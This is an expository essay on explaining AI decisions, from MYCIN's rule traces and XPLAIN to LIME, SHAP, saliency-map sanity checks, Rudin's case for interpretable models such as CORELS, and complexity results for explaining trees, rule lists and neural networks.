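MYCIN can give a trace of its reasoning but not a justification for its rules. Randall Davis, who developed the explanation facility, had already pointed out in 1976 that the program answered WHY in only one sense, by showing which rule needed a fact and what that rule would conclude. It could not tell a student why the rule should be believed.

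Adding the chain would help, but each arrow in it raises another question, and the answers soon lead into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey concluded that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches something they already understand, such as why blackened teeth are bad. When he asked physicians to justify rules they followed, they often couldn't supply the missing steps, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't recalling steps they normally went through.

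People can also learn a rule from a false justification. Medical students long remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this account, but Clancey still considered it a useful memory aid.

### Why ask about age before alcohol?

Clancey's other main criticism concerned strategy, the plan that determines what to investigate first. MYCIN's rule 535 has five conditions, in this order:

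1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is some evidence for pneumococcus (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

MYCIN checks a rule's conditions from first to last and stops when one fails, so their order determines which questions it asks, even though the order of conditions joined by AND makes no difference in logic. Because the age condition comes before the alcoholism condition, a doctor treating a toddler isn't asked about the toddler's drinking. A student who reads the rule could easily mistake the age condition for a medical claim that these bacteria mainly infect adults.

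More importantly, the order of the first and third conditions makes MYCIN establish whether the patient has meningitis before determining which type it is. Working from a general diagnosis to a specific one is a strategy worth teaching, but MYCIN follows it only because the people who wrote the rules put the conditions in that order, and the program has no record of why they did.

In other places the order has no meaning. When several rules bear on the same goal, MYCIN tries them by number, the order in which people entered them. It can therefore ask about alcoholism before steroids because rule 535 comes before rule 543. In one consultation, its questions jumped from neurosurgery to crowded housing, alcohol, hospital infection, throat and ear infections, removal of the spleen, and burns. A student trying to learn from this sequence would be wrong to assume that an expert had planned it.

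### Writing the strategy down

Clancey answered his own criticism with NEOMYCIN, a reconstruction of MYCIN that he developed with his colleague Letsinger. It separates medical knowledge from the plan for using it. The medical part arranges diseases in a hierarchy, with labelled links for relations such as "cause" and "subtype". The plan consists of *meta-rules*, which are rules for deciding what to do next, grouped into tasks such as pursuing a hypothesis.

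Under one meta-rule, the program pursues the unusual causes of its current hypothesis, if there are any. When the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the unusual causes, finds gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and listeria, and investigates each in turn. The meta-rule doesn't mention any disease, so the program can give a student the general principle as well as its application to the case.

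MYCIN already had some meta-rules, but they were much more specific. One, for pelvic abscesses, put rules that mentioned Enterobacteriaceae ahead of rules that mentioned gram-positive rods. The principle behind it is to consider common causes first, but the program had no record of that principle.

For the reconstruction, the team spent many hours consulting the people who wrote the original rules to work out what each condition was for. MYCIN was small by later standards, and upkeep is a much greater problem in very large rule bases. Clancey also warned that the new format could burden experts by asking them to classify their knowledge as well as state it. Even then, some of the strategy remained implicit. NEOMYCIN considered alternative diseases on the same level before subtypes only because of the order of its meta-rules.

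A separate demonstration program gave medical reasons for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It restated the facts used in the rules as steps in a standard account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. The reader still had to know that the organisms could then travel through the blood to the brain's membranes.

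### A program that keeps the reasons for its own code

Swartout thought the reasons for a program's steps were lost when people wrote it. A programmer has to know why a step is there but can leave that knowledge out of the code, because the program can run without it, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder does. His system, XPLAIN, therefore writes the advice program itself and records how it arrived at each part.

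His test case was the digitalis adviser. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one, and some patients are more sensitive than others. XPLAIN starts with a *domain model*, which contains facts about causes, and *domain principles*, which are general methods. For example, the domain model includes the fact that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis all make it more likely that parts of the heart will override its normal pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous disturbance called ventricular fibrillation. One domain principle is to check for any finding that adds to a danger the drug also causes, and to reduce the dose if the patient has that finding.

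XPLAIN searches the model for findings that fit this principle. It finds low potassium and high calcium, writes code to check for each, and records the principle and facts it used.

The benefit appears when a doctor asks why the finished program asks for the patient's potassium level. It replies that it is trying to anticipate digitalis poisoning, explains how low potassium and digitalis contribute to the same danger, and adds that it will reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks about calcium, the program gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium. The older adviser, when asked about calcium, replied only that its top goal was to begin therapy, that checking sensitivities was one step towards this, and that it was now checking calcium.

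Having to state the reasons also exposed an error. The old program treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as a condition that made patients more sensitive to digitalis, and its trace accurately reported this mistaken step. When Swartout tried to justify the step, myxedema did not fit the principle. He went back to the medical literature and found that the disease instead slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys, so it needed a different correction.

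As with NEOMYCIN, the improvement took a lot of work. Swartout reported that deciding how to represent the facts and principles took a major effort, and that writing the advice program was relatively easy once they were encoded. XPLAIN recreated major portions of the adviser, but Swartout still had to add the routines for judging whether treatment was working, the rules for adjusting later doses, and the model of how the body gets rid of the drug.

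Some of XPLAIN's choices still had no recorded reason. In one example, the program multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 because the patient's calcium is high, giving 0.20. It can print this formula and explain why high calcium calls for a lower dose. But XPLAIN prompted the system's developer for the numerical weights it needed, so a doctor who wanted to know why the figure was 0.8 and not 0.7 would have to ask the developer.

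The facts in the domain model could also be wrong. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalled that in the 1970s his group had thought of a rule's justification as objective documentation of why it was correct. He had come to see it as a rationale written afterwards, which helps later readers interpret and improve the rule but doesn't prove it right. In 1975 he had labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but he now thought it would have been more accurate to call them the team's representations of what three particular doctors knew.

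### Which explanations persuaded auditors?

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) compared the effects of trace, justification and strategy explanations on twenty practising auditors. The auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system that performed diagnostic auditing tasks and provided all three types of explanation. Ye and Johnson measured how the auditors' beliefs about these conclusions changed. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications were the most effective type.

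The sample was small and came from a single profession. The experiment also measured acceptance rather than whether users understood the system or noticed its mistakes; later experiments tested comprehension directly. Ye and Johnson expected similar results in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In such fields, a user may have little basis for judging a conclusion except how convincing the explanation sounds.

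A dissertation on the same subject, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, also found that justifications strongly influenced users. Whether the system gave justifications even affected users' ratings of its ease of use, although it made no difference to the actual ease of use. This looks like a halo effect, in which one attractive feature improves people's opinion of everything else.

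MYCIN's design therefore could not guarantee that the explanations users found most persuasive were correct. Its trace came directly from the computation, but a justification has to draw on knowledge that people add separately. That knowledge can be convincing and wrong, as in the story about bacteria eating glucose.

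## What does a statistical classifier leave unexplained?

MYCIN explained its outputs by printing the rule it was applying. A neural network also computes each output in a definite series of steps, but these are multiplications and additions, often billions of them, and none corresponds to a rule that a program could look up and print.

Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, wrote that what a network has learned sits in its numerical coefficients and "is not accessible outside that net". He called this the Problem of Opacity and considered it the most serious limitation of networks. The problem gets worse as the knowledge becomes more *distributed*, meaning that each thing the network has learned is spread across many weights and each weight contributes to many such things. Someone can explain why Winston's program rejected an arch by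 pointing to one link, the contact between the uprights. A fully distributed network has no such separable part, and so provides "nothing that we can use as pieces of explanation".

Minsky expected the lack of parts to limit learning too, because it makes it hard to tell what to credit for a success. He thought large uniform networks would eventually stall on harder problems. They have kept improving as they have grown, so that forecast now looks wrong, but his point about explanation doesn't depend on it. He conceded that large symbolic expressions can also be opaque, and researchers have since identified some interpretable features inside networks.

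He also suspected that the human brain never solved this problem but evolved a way around it, in which some parts of the brain learn to predict what other parts do, mostly by observing them from outside, "as though they were like miniature scientists". The resulting model can be useful even if it is wrong. A perfect copy of a network would be no easier to understand than the network, so a helpful model has to be simpler and use concepts the observer already has. The most popular methods for explaining classifiers now work in much the same way, although the smallest classifiers don't need them.

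### Two explanations for one loan

Suppose a lender has records of 2,372 past borrowers and wants to predict who will default. In this invented example, the records show whether each borrower had a large credit card debt, whether the card balance was close to its limit, and whether the borrower had recently missed a payment. The table gives the number who defaulted in each group:

| | Neither large debt nor near limit | Both | Large debt only | Near limit only |
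|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No missed payment** | 200 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 5 of 45 | 20 of 30 |
| **Missed payment** | 80 of 160 | 100 of 125 | 1 of 3 | 8 of 9 |

The lender first fits a logistic regression that uses only debt and missed payments:

score = −1.3 + 1.2 (if large debt) + 1.4 (if missed payment)

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. An applicant with a large debt and a missed payment scores −1.3 + 1.2 + 1.4 = 1.3, which means a 79% chance of default. Each term is a *feature contribution*, and together they make up the whole calculation. They also show the effect of changing a feature; for example, without the missed payment, the score would be −0.1 and the probability 48%.

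The lender then adds the third feature and fits the model again:

score = −1.4 − 0.7 (if large debt) + 2.1 (if near limit) + 1.4 (if missed payment)

If the same applicant is also near the card limit, the score is now 1.4 and the probability 80%. For the 96% of borrowers who have both card problems or neither, no prediction changes by much more than two percentage points. But the weight for debt has changed sign because of the other 87 borrowers, whose predictions change a great deal. Someone who owes a lot but is nowhere near the limit must have a high limit, probably because other lenders thought them reliable, and few of these borrowers defaulted.

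The applicant could therefore receive two faithful explanations of almost the same prediction, one in which the debt counts against them and one in which it counts in their favour. Neither explanation implies that borrowing more would make an applicant less risky to lend to.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) notes that a linear model may associate vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

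### What makes a model transparent?

Lipton challenged the common assumption that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. He found that people could mean several different things by calling a model transparent.

*Simulatability* means a person can take in the whole model at once and work through its calculation in a reasonable time. The lender's models easily meet this standard, but a linear model with ten thousand features does not. Lipton concluded that no type of model is interpretable by nature, since a compact neural network may be easier to follow than an unwieldy list of rules or a very deep decision tree.

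*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A model with obscure inputs is not decomposable, however simple its arithmetic. In his own work on hospital records, Lipton found that linear models could approach the accuracy of a neural network only if he gave them heavily processed features, and with those features they were no longer decomposable. The network's inputs could be nearly raw measurements, which a doctor could understand.

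*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a single best solution, but they had no such guarantee for deep networks when Lipton wrote. He accepted that linear models had the advantage here, though he pointed out that people are not transparent in any of these ways.

A model can pass all of these tests and still lack a justification. Lipton recalls a 2015 study by Rich Caruana and colleagues, in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. Doctors could see the suspicious association because the model was readable, but they had to know about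 hospital practice to explain it.

### A small model of one decision

When a model is too large to read, a separate method can explain its output afterwards. This is called a *post-hoc explanation*. LIME, one of the best-known methods, explains a single decision. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by changing some of a loan applicant's answers, and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original, and uses that model's weights as the explanation.

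LIME's explanations describe the classifier only near that one input, and only as well as a straight line can. They also depend on how LIME alters the copies of the input. If it changed the lender's two card features independently, it would test the classifier on many borrowers who owe a lot but are far from their limit, and few such borrowers exist. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) add in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* that there is no agreed measure for choosing between LIME and its close variants.

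SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a jointly earned payoff among the players. Here the players are features, and the payoff is the difference between the output being explained and the average output. SHAP reveals the feature values one at a time, measures how the expected output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

An invented example shows both the method and a weakness. A model gives patients a risk score based on two drugs that partly counteract each other:

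| | Without drug B | With drug B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without drug A** | 0 | 2 |
| **With drug A** | 3 | 1 |

If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 1.5. One patient takes both drugs and scores 1. Revealing drug A first raises the expected score from 1.5 to 2, and revealing drug B then lowers it to 1. In the opposite order, revealing drug B leaves the expected score at 1.5, and revealing drug A then lowers it to 1. Drug A's changes are +0.5 and −0.5, which average 0. Drug B's are −1 and 0, which average −0.5. The two averages add up to −0.5, which is this patient's score minus the average score.

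SHAP therefore gives drug A no importance, even though stopping drug A would double the patient's score from 1 to 2. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes this cancelling as a general limitation of Shapley values for single predictions. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs more serious cases, in which the only relevant feature scores zero and the irrelevant features do not. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces such failures to how SHAP fills in the unknown features. In the drug example, SHAP averaged over them. The paper keeps Shapley's rule for dividing the payoff but proposes a different way to calculate the payoff.

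The person who prepares the data can also affect the result. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives a method for grouping a feature such as age into bands so that the feature moves up or down SHAP's ranking. An auditor who looks for discrimination by checking whether age or race ranks highly could therefore miss it.

### Maps that survive without the network

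For photographs, the usual post-hoc explanation is a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that matter most to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient ∂S/∂x, the rate at which the score S for a class changes as a pixel x changes. Other kinds are meant to produce a cleaner picture. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network, while GradCAM takes its gradients at a late layer and produces a coarser map.

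A saliency map marks a place in the image but doesn't show what the network computes from it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps of a husky photograph that look essentially the same, though one marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute".

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They took trained networks, including one trained on everyday photographs, and replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. At each stage they compared the new map with the original. Random weights contain nothing the network learned, so a map that explained the trained network should change.

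Gradient and GradCAM maps changed when parts of the network were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from a combination of it with GradCAM, stayed the same however much of the network was random. With *integrated gradients*, which adds up gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers were randomized, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the class stopped resembling the original almost at once.

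In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten 0 as positive evidence, much as a person might expect from a working classifier. The maps that failed also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that finds outlines without any training. People readily accept an outlined bird as the reason for the label "bird", so these maps are plausible even when they aren't faithful.

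Later work has found limits in the tests but has not vindicated saliency maps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depended on the task. When each image held two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the randomisation test but drops one of the original similarity measures, since such scores can stay high merely because both maps come from the same image. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a method must pass to count as an explanation, but passing is not enough.

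Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested saliency methods on datasets built from logical rules, so they knew which inputs each decision required. Every method they analysed missed some of the necessary information in at least some scenarios.

### Rudin's case for leaving black boxes alone

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions people should use *inherently interpretable models* instead of trying to explain *black boxes*. A black box is a model that is too complicated to understand or that a company keeps secret. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough to serve as its own explanation.

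Her main argument is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the black box. If it were, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

A second model that agrees with a classifier's outputs doesn't necessarily explain them either. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race in the data. A separate model that uses race could imitate its predictions fairly well and produce the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", although the original never used race. Rudin would call such accounts "summaries of predictions".

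She has practical objections too. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information. If people enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 73% of forms will contain a mistake. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge. A judge who can't see how the score is calculated may not realise this, and has no clear way to adjust for it.

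Rudin's alternative comes from CORELS, a program that learns short lists of rules. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) applied it to 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether each would face a new charge within two years. A typical result was:

```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male then predict yes
else if age is 21–22 and prior offences are 2–3 then predict yes
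else if prior offences are more than 3 then predict yes
else predict no
```

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ set to 0.005, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least half a percentage point to be included. Checking every list would take far too long, so the program discards groups of lists once it can prove that none of them could beat the best one so far. It also keeps only the best ordering of each set of conditions. With 100 possible conditions and lists of up to five, that step alone cuts the worst case from about 9.1 billion partial lists to 390 million. The final list is provably the best for the training data under this formula.

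In ten rounds of testing on people left out of the training data, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Predicting no new charges for everyone would be right about 54% of the time, so neither result is impressive. Both wrongly predicted new charges more often for black defendants than for white ones. A possible reason is easy to find with the rule list, because it uses only age, sex and past offences, and the black defendants in the data tended to be younger and to have longer records.

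COMPAS is a weak comparison for this purpose. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The result suggests that its secrecy and 130 questions gained nothing, but is little evidence about neural networks. Rudin does cite other studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending no better than interpretable ones. But the rule list, like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, comes with no reasons. A 19-year-old man can see exactly how it classified him, but not why being 19 and male should count.

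### Why a simple model might be waiting to be found

Rudin calls the widely assumed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data with meaningful features, and suggests why accurate simple models might be common. A finite dataset can't single out one best model. Many models may come within, say, 1% of the best accuracy while making different predictions about individuals. She calls these models the *Rashomon set*, a name that recalls Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

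Rudin presents this as a hypothesis. The set may not be large for a particular problem, and even when it contains a simple model, finding that model can be computationally hard. Her evidence comes mostly from applied work. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%, and her team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, where the organisers had asked for a black box and an explanation of it, interpretable models performed just as well as black boxes.

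By the same argument, people can learn less from the model they choose. The lender's two regressions make nearly the same predictions for most borrowers, but a large debt counts against a borrower in one and in the borrower's favour in the other. Each explanation is true of its own model, but the data alone gives little reason to prefer either as an account of why people default. Rudin regards having several models to choose from as an advantage, because an expert can pick the one that makes most sense. She also states that the weights in a purely predictive model do not reveal causes.

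### What readability costs now

Rudin wrote before *tabular foundation models* existed. These are neural networks trained in advance on many tables. Given a new table, such a network takes the labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without further training. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared one of these networks, TabICLv2, with older methods on four collections of datasets. The older methods included CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the explainable boosting machine (EBM). The EBM learns a curve for each feature and adds up the results, so a person can inspect every contribution.

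| Average accuracy | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC-18** (69 datasets) | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| **TabArena-Lite** (38) | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| **TALENT** (181) | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| **BeyondArena** (98) | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

Rudin's claim holds up well against combinations of trees, which were the standard for accuracy when she wrote. The EBM is never more than two points behind CatBoost and is very slightly ahead on one collection. It does worse against the foundation model, trailing by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Plain logistic regression is well behind everything else. These tests used at most 1,600 training rows, so the gaps could be different with much more data.

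Averages also hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal importance. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701, close to the 0.716 of XGBoost, another method that combines trees. On a different dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, while a single decision tree reached 0.932. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. Someone who wants a readable classifier therefore has to try several before concluding that readability reduces accuracy.

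Eisenberg and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with a hybrid. For each new case, their system uses TabICLv2 to find similar past cases and fits a linear model for that case alone. It comes within 1.6 points of TabICLv2 on all four collections, and its feature contributions add up exactly to the score. But the contributions don't show how the features affected the choice of similar cases and, through that choice, the model's weights, so a feature with a weight of zero may still have changed the answer. A loan applicant would get a short, correct sum, but the numbers in it would depend on the kind of opaque network Minsky described.

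*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) presents a method that makes each prediction a weighted average of the labels of past cases, so a user can see which cases counted most. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that of existing foundation models. In tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, the method scored between half a point and five points below TabICLv2. Its explanations also leave out how the network determines which past cases count as similar.

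For photographs, where the raw features are only pixel values, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows, and these weighted similarities actually determine the output. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were adapted from. The user can see which two patches the network matched, but the network measures similarity with learned weights, so the explanation can't show whether colour, shape or texture made the patches alike.

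For text, the readable option is a linear model with one weight for each word. Anyone can inspect the weights, but the model gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score because it records only which words appear, not how they relate to each other. Large language models can tell such sentences apart, and no model that a person can read performs nearly as well on general language tasks.

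## Is a symbolic model provably easier to explain?

The usual case for readable models, which Lipton had already questioned, rests on examples and intuition. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) sought a proof instead. They chose a precise question about a single output and worked out how much computation it takes to answer that question for each type of model. If it takes far less for decision trees than for neural networks, trees are easier to explain in that one respect.

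### Three questions about one decision

Suppose a lender awards points for five yes-or-no facts about an applicant and approves the loan if the total is at least 5. The story is fictional, but the numbers come from an example in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025).

| | Points if yes | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady job** | +5 | yes |
| **Savings** | +1 | no |
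| **Missed payment** | −3 | no |
| **Owns a home** | +2 | yes |
| **Other loans** | −1 | yes |

The applicant's total is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, so the model approves the loan.

The *smallest change* is the fewest facts that would have to differ to flip the output. Here it is one, since without the job the total would be 1.

A *sufficient reason* is a set of feature values that fixes the output whatever the other features are. The steady job and the clean payment record are not enough, because someone with both could still have no savings, no home and another loan, for a total of 4. Adding the home keeps the total at 6 or more, so the smallest sufficient reason contains three facts.

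The *share of completions* measures how close a set of facts comes to being sufficient. With the job and the clean record fixed, there are eight ways to fill in the other three facts. Seven of them lead to approval, so the share is 7/8.

All three answers depend only on which applicants the model approves, so a neural network that approved exactly the same applicants would have the same sufficient reasons. The type of model affects only how hard those reasons are to find. With five features, a computer can try all 32 possible applicants, but with a hundred there are about 10³⁰, so it needs a faster method.

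### Which models have a shortcut?

Barceló and colleagues compared *decision diagrams*, *perceptrons* and *multilayer networks*. The decision diagrams were their symbolic models. They work like decision trees, which test one feature at a time and branch on the result until they reach an output, but separate branches of a diagram can merge again, and no path tests the same feature twice. A perceptron, in their sense, is a single weighted sum with a cut-off, like the lender's model. A multilayer network feeds the results of many such sums into further sums.

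| | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Smallest change** | fast | fast | hard to search (NP-complete) |
| **Smallest sufficient reason** | hard to search (NP-complete) | fast | harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| **Share of completions** | fast | hard to count (#P-complete) | hard to count (#P-complete) |

A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. A fast method for one such problem would give fast methods for all of them, and most researchers believe none exists. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. A #P-complete problem requires counting all the solutions, which researchers believe is harder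 still.

Multilayer networks are the hardest to explain, or tied for hardest, on all three questions, because a network with suitable weights can imitate any logic circuit. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a unit that outputs a + b − 1, or 0 when that is negative, computes "a and b". A unit that outputs 1 − a computes "not a". Finding out how to flip a network's output can therefore amount to solving a logic puzzle. Even confirming that a proposed reason is sufficient is hard for a network, because any combination of values for the other features might be a counterexample. Finding the smallest sufficient reason means searching through sets of features, each of which is hard to check.

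Finding the best short linear explanation for a network, of the kind LIME produces, is similarly difficult. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) shows that the task combines a search over sets of features with a counting problem and is hard for a complexity class that allows both, so a practical method has to approximate the best explanation.

Neither decision diagrams nor perceptrons are easier to explain overall. To find a perceptron's smallest sufficient reason, the smallest set of facts that guarantees its decision, a program ranks the facts by how much each one helps the output, then adds them in that order until the remaining facts can no longer reverse the decision. A decision tree has no such ranking, because a feature can be decisive on one branch and irrelevant on another.

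The advantage is reversed for the share of completions. A path that tests three yes-or-no features covers exactly one-eighth of all possible inputs, so a program can add up the shares of the paths that end in "yes". For a perceptron, the program has to count the combinations of weights that reach the cut-off. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is known to be hard. The perceptron's disadvantage is smaller than the table suggests, because Barceló and colleagues also show that a program can quickly approximate the count. Under standard assumptions, a program can't do this for a multilayer network.

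A perceptron is a statistical classifier, but it is easier to explain than the symbolic model on one of the three questions. The large gap in the table is between models with one layer of arithmetic and models with several. Barceló and colleagues also found some evidence that adding more layers makes explanation harder. The smallest change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, under an additional assumption and with limits on the precision of the weights.

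### A condition that made no difference

The standard way to explain a decision tree's output is to read out the path that led to it. Here is a tree for the rule "x1 or x2":

```
Is x1 true?
   yes: output YES
   no:  Is x2 true?
           yes: output YES
           no:  output NO
```

If x1 is false and x2 is true, the path is "x1 is false and x2 is true, so the output is YES". But x2 is enough by itself, because the output would also have been YES if x1 had been true.

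The path records exactly which tests the tree ran, starting with x1. It misleads only when someone reads it as a reason for the output. Suppose x1 stands for a fever, x2 for a rash, and YES for a referral to a specialist. A doctor who is told "no fever, but a rash" could easily conclude, wrongly, that the absence of a fever counted in favour of the referral.

Testing x2 first would only move the problem to patients who have a fever and no rash. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that this happens with any number of features joined by "or". Whatever order the designer chooses, the tree has to test another feature after each "no". With twenty features, even the smallest correct tree has a path to YES that contains nineteen failed tests and one successful test, and only the successful test is needed to explain the YES.

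Izza and colleagues then measured how common the problem is. They trained trees on a large collection of public datasets using two learning programs, one designed to produce interpretable trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the trees from that program contained at least one unnecessary feature, compared with 46.9% for the other program. They also found unnecessary features in 24 published example trees, many from textbooks, and in trees that other researchers had optimised to be as small as possible. One of these small trees, for the same kind of data as COMPAS, had five paths, and three were redundant.

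The trees from the interpretable learner were at most six tests deep, so a reader could probably cope with the extra conditions. Deep trees are worse. In one tree for thyroid disease, a path contained 40 tests where five or six features were sufficient. The program that built this tree can test the same feature several times on one path, with a different threshold each time, which probably explains part of the difference.

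A program can quickly remove the unnecessary features from a path. It tries leaving out each feature in turn, and if the tree can then reach only the same output as before, the program drops that feature for good. For the interpretable learner's trees, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree, compared with 70 seconds for training. The result is an *irreducible* reason, which means that no feature in it can be dropped. A different reason may have fewer features, and finding the smallest one is the NP-complete problem in the table.

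Some researchers think these results refute Rudin's position that a simple model can serve as its own explanation. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) concludes that decision trees should not serve as explanations and need explaining themselves. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes their supposed interpretability as a misconception. This conclusion is too strong for a reader who wants to know what the tree did, because the path shows that completely. The objection does apply to people who treat the path as a list of the facts that mattered. But a program can remove the surplus conditions in a fraction of a second, so the tree still has a large advantage over a network.

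### Rule lists are harder than trees

Rule lists look at least as readable as trees, but the order of the rules complicates their explanations, because a rule applies only if every rule before it has failed. For example, the CORELS list for predicting new charges ends in "else predict no", which has no conditions. For a 30-year-old woman with one past offence, the prediction is "no", and the reason has to come from why the three earlier rules didn't apply. Her age and her one offence are sufficient to explain the prediction. Her sex and her one offence are also sufficient, since her one offence excludes her from two of the rules and the other applies only to young men. Both reasons are correct and neither can be shortened, but the list provides no basis for choosing between them.

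A reason can even have nothing in common with the rule that produced the output. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give an example that works like this:

```
if A and B then NO
else if not C then YES
else NO
```

When A, B and C are all true, the first rule outputs NO, and "A and B" is an irreducible reason for that output. But C alone is also sufficient for NO, because the only rule that outputs YES requires C to be false.

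Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that finding even one irreducible reason is NP-hard for rule lists, although it is fast for trees. They turned a logic puzzle into a rule list by writing "if this constraint is broken then NO" for each constraint and ending with "else YES". Deciding whether the list can ever output YES amounts to solving the puzzle.

This result is about the worst possible lists, and people don't train classifiers to encode difficult puzzles. When Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested lists of the kind people use in practice, programs for solving logic problems found reasons very efficiently and could usually find all of them. With a list of four rules, a person can find the reasons by hand.

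### Putting simple models together

In methods such as XGBoost, many small trees vote on the output. Each tree is easy to read, but Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that questions about the combined vote are as hard to answer as they are for neural networks. The difficulty remains even if every tree is limited to a small fixed size, because it comes from the voting.

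Using fewer trees makes explanations easier to compute. A program can analyse a vote among three trees with eight outputs each by checking all 8³ = 512 combinations of one output per tree. With a hundred trees, there are 8¹⁰⁰ combinations. If the number of trees is small and fixed, most of the questions that Bassan and colleagues studied can be answered quickly, though finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard. They therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. However, a reader would find the deep trees harder to follow.

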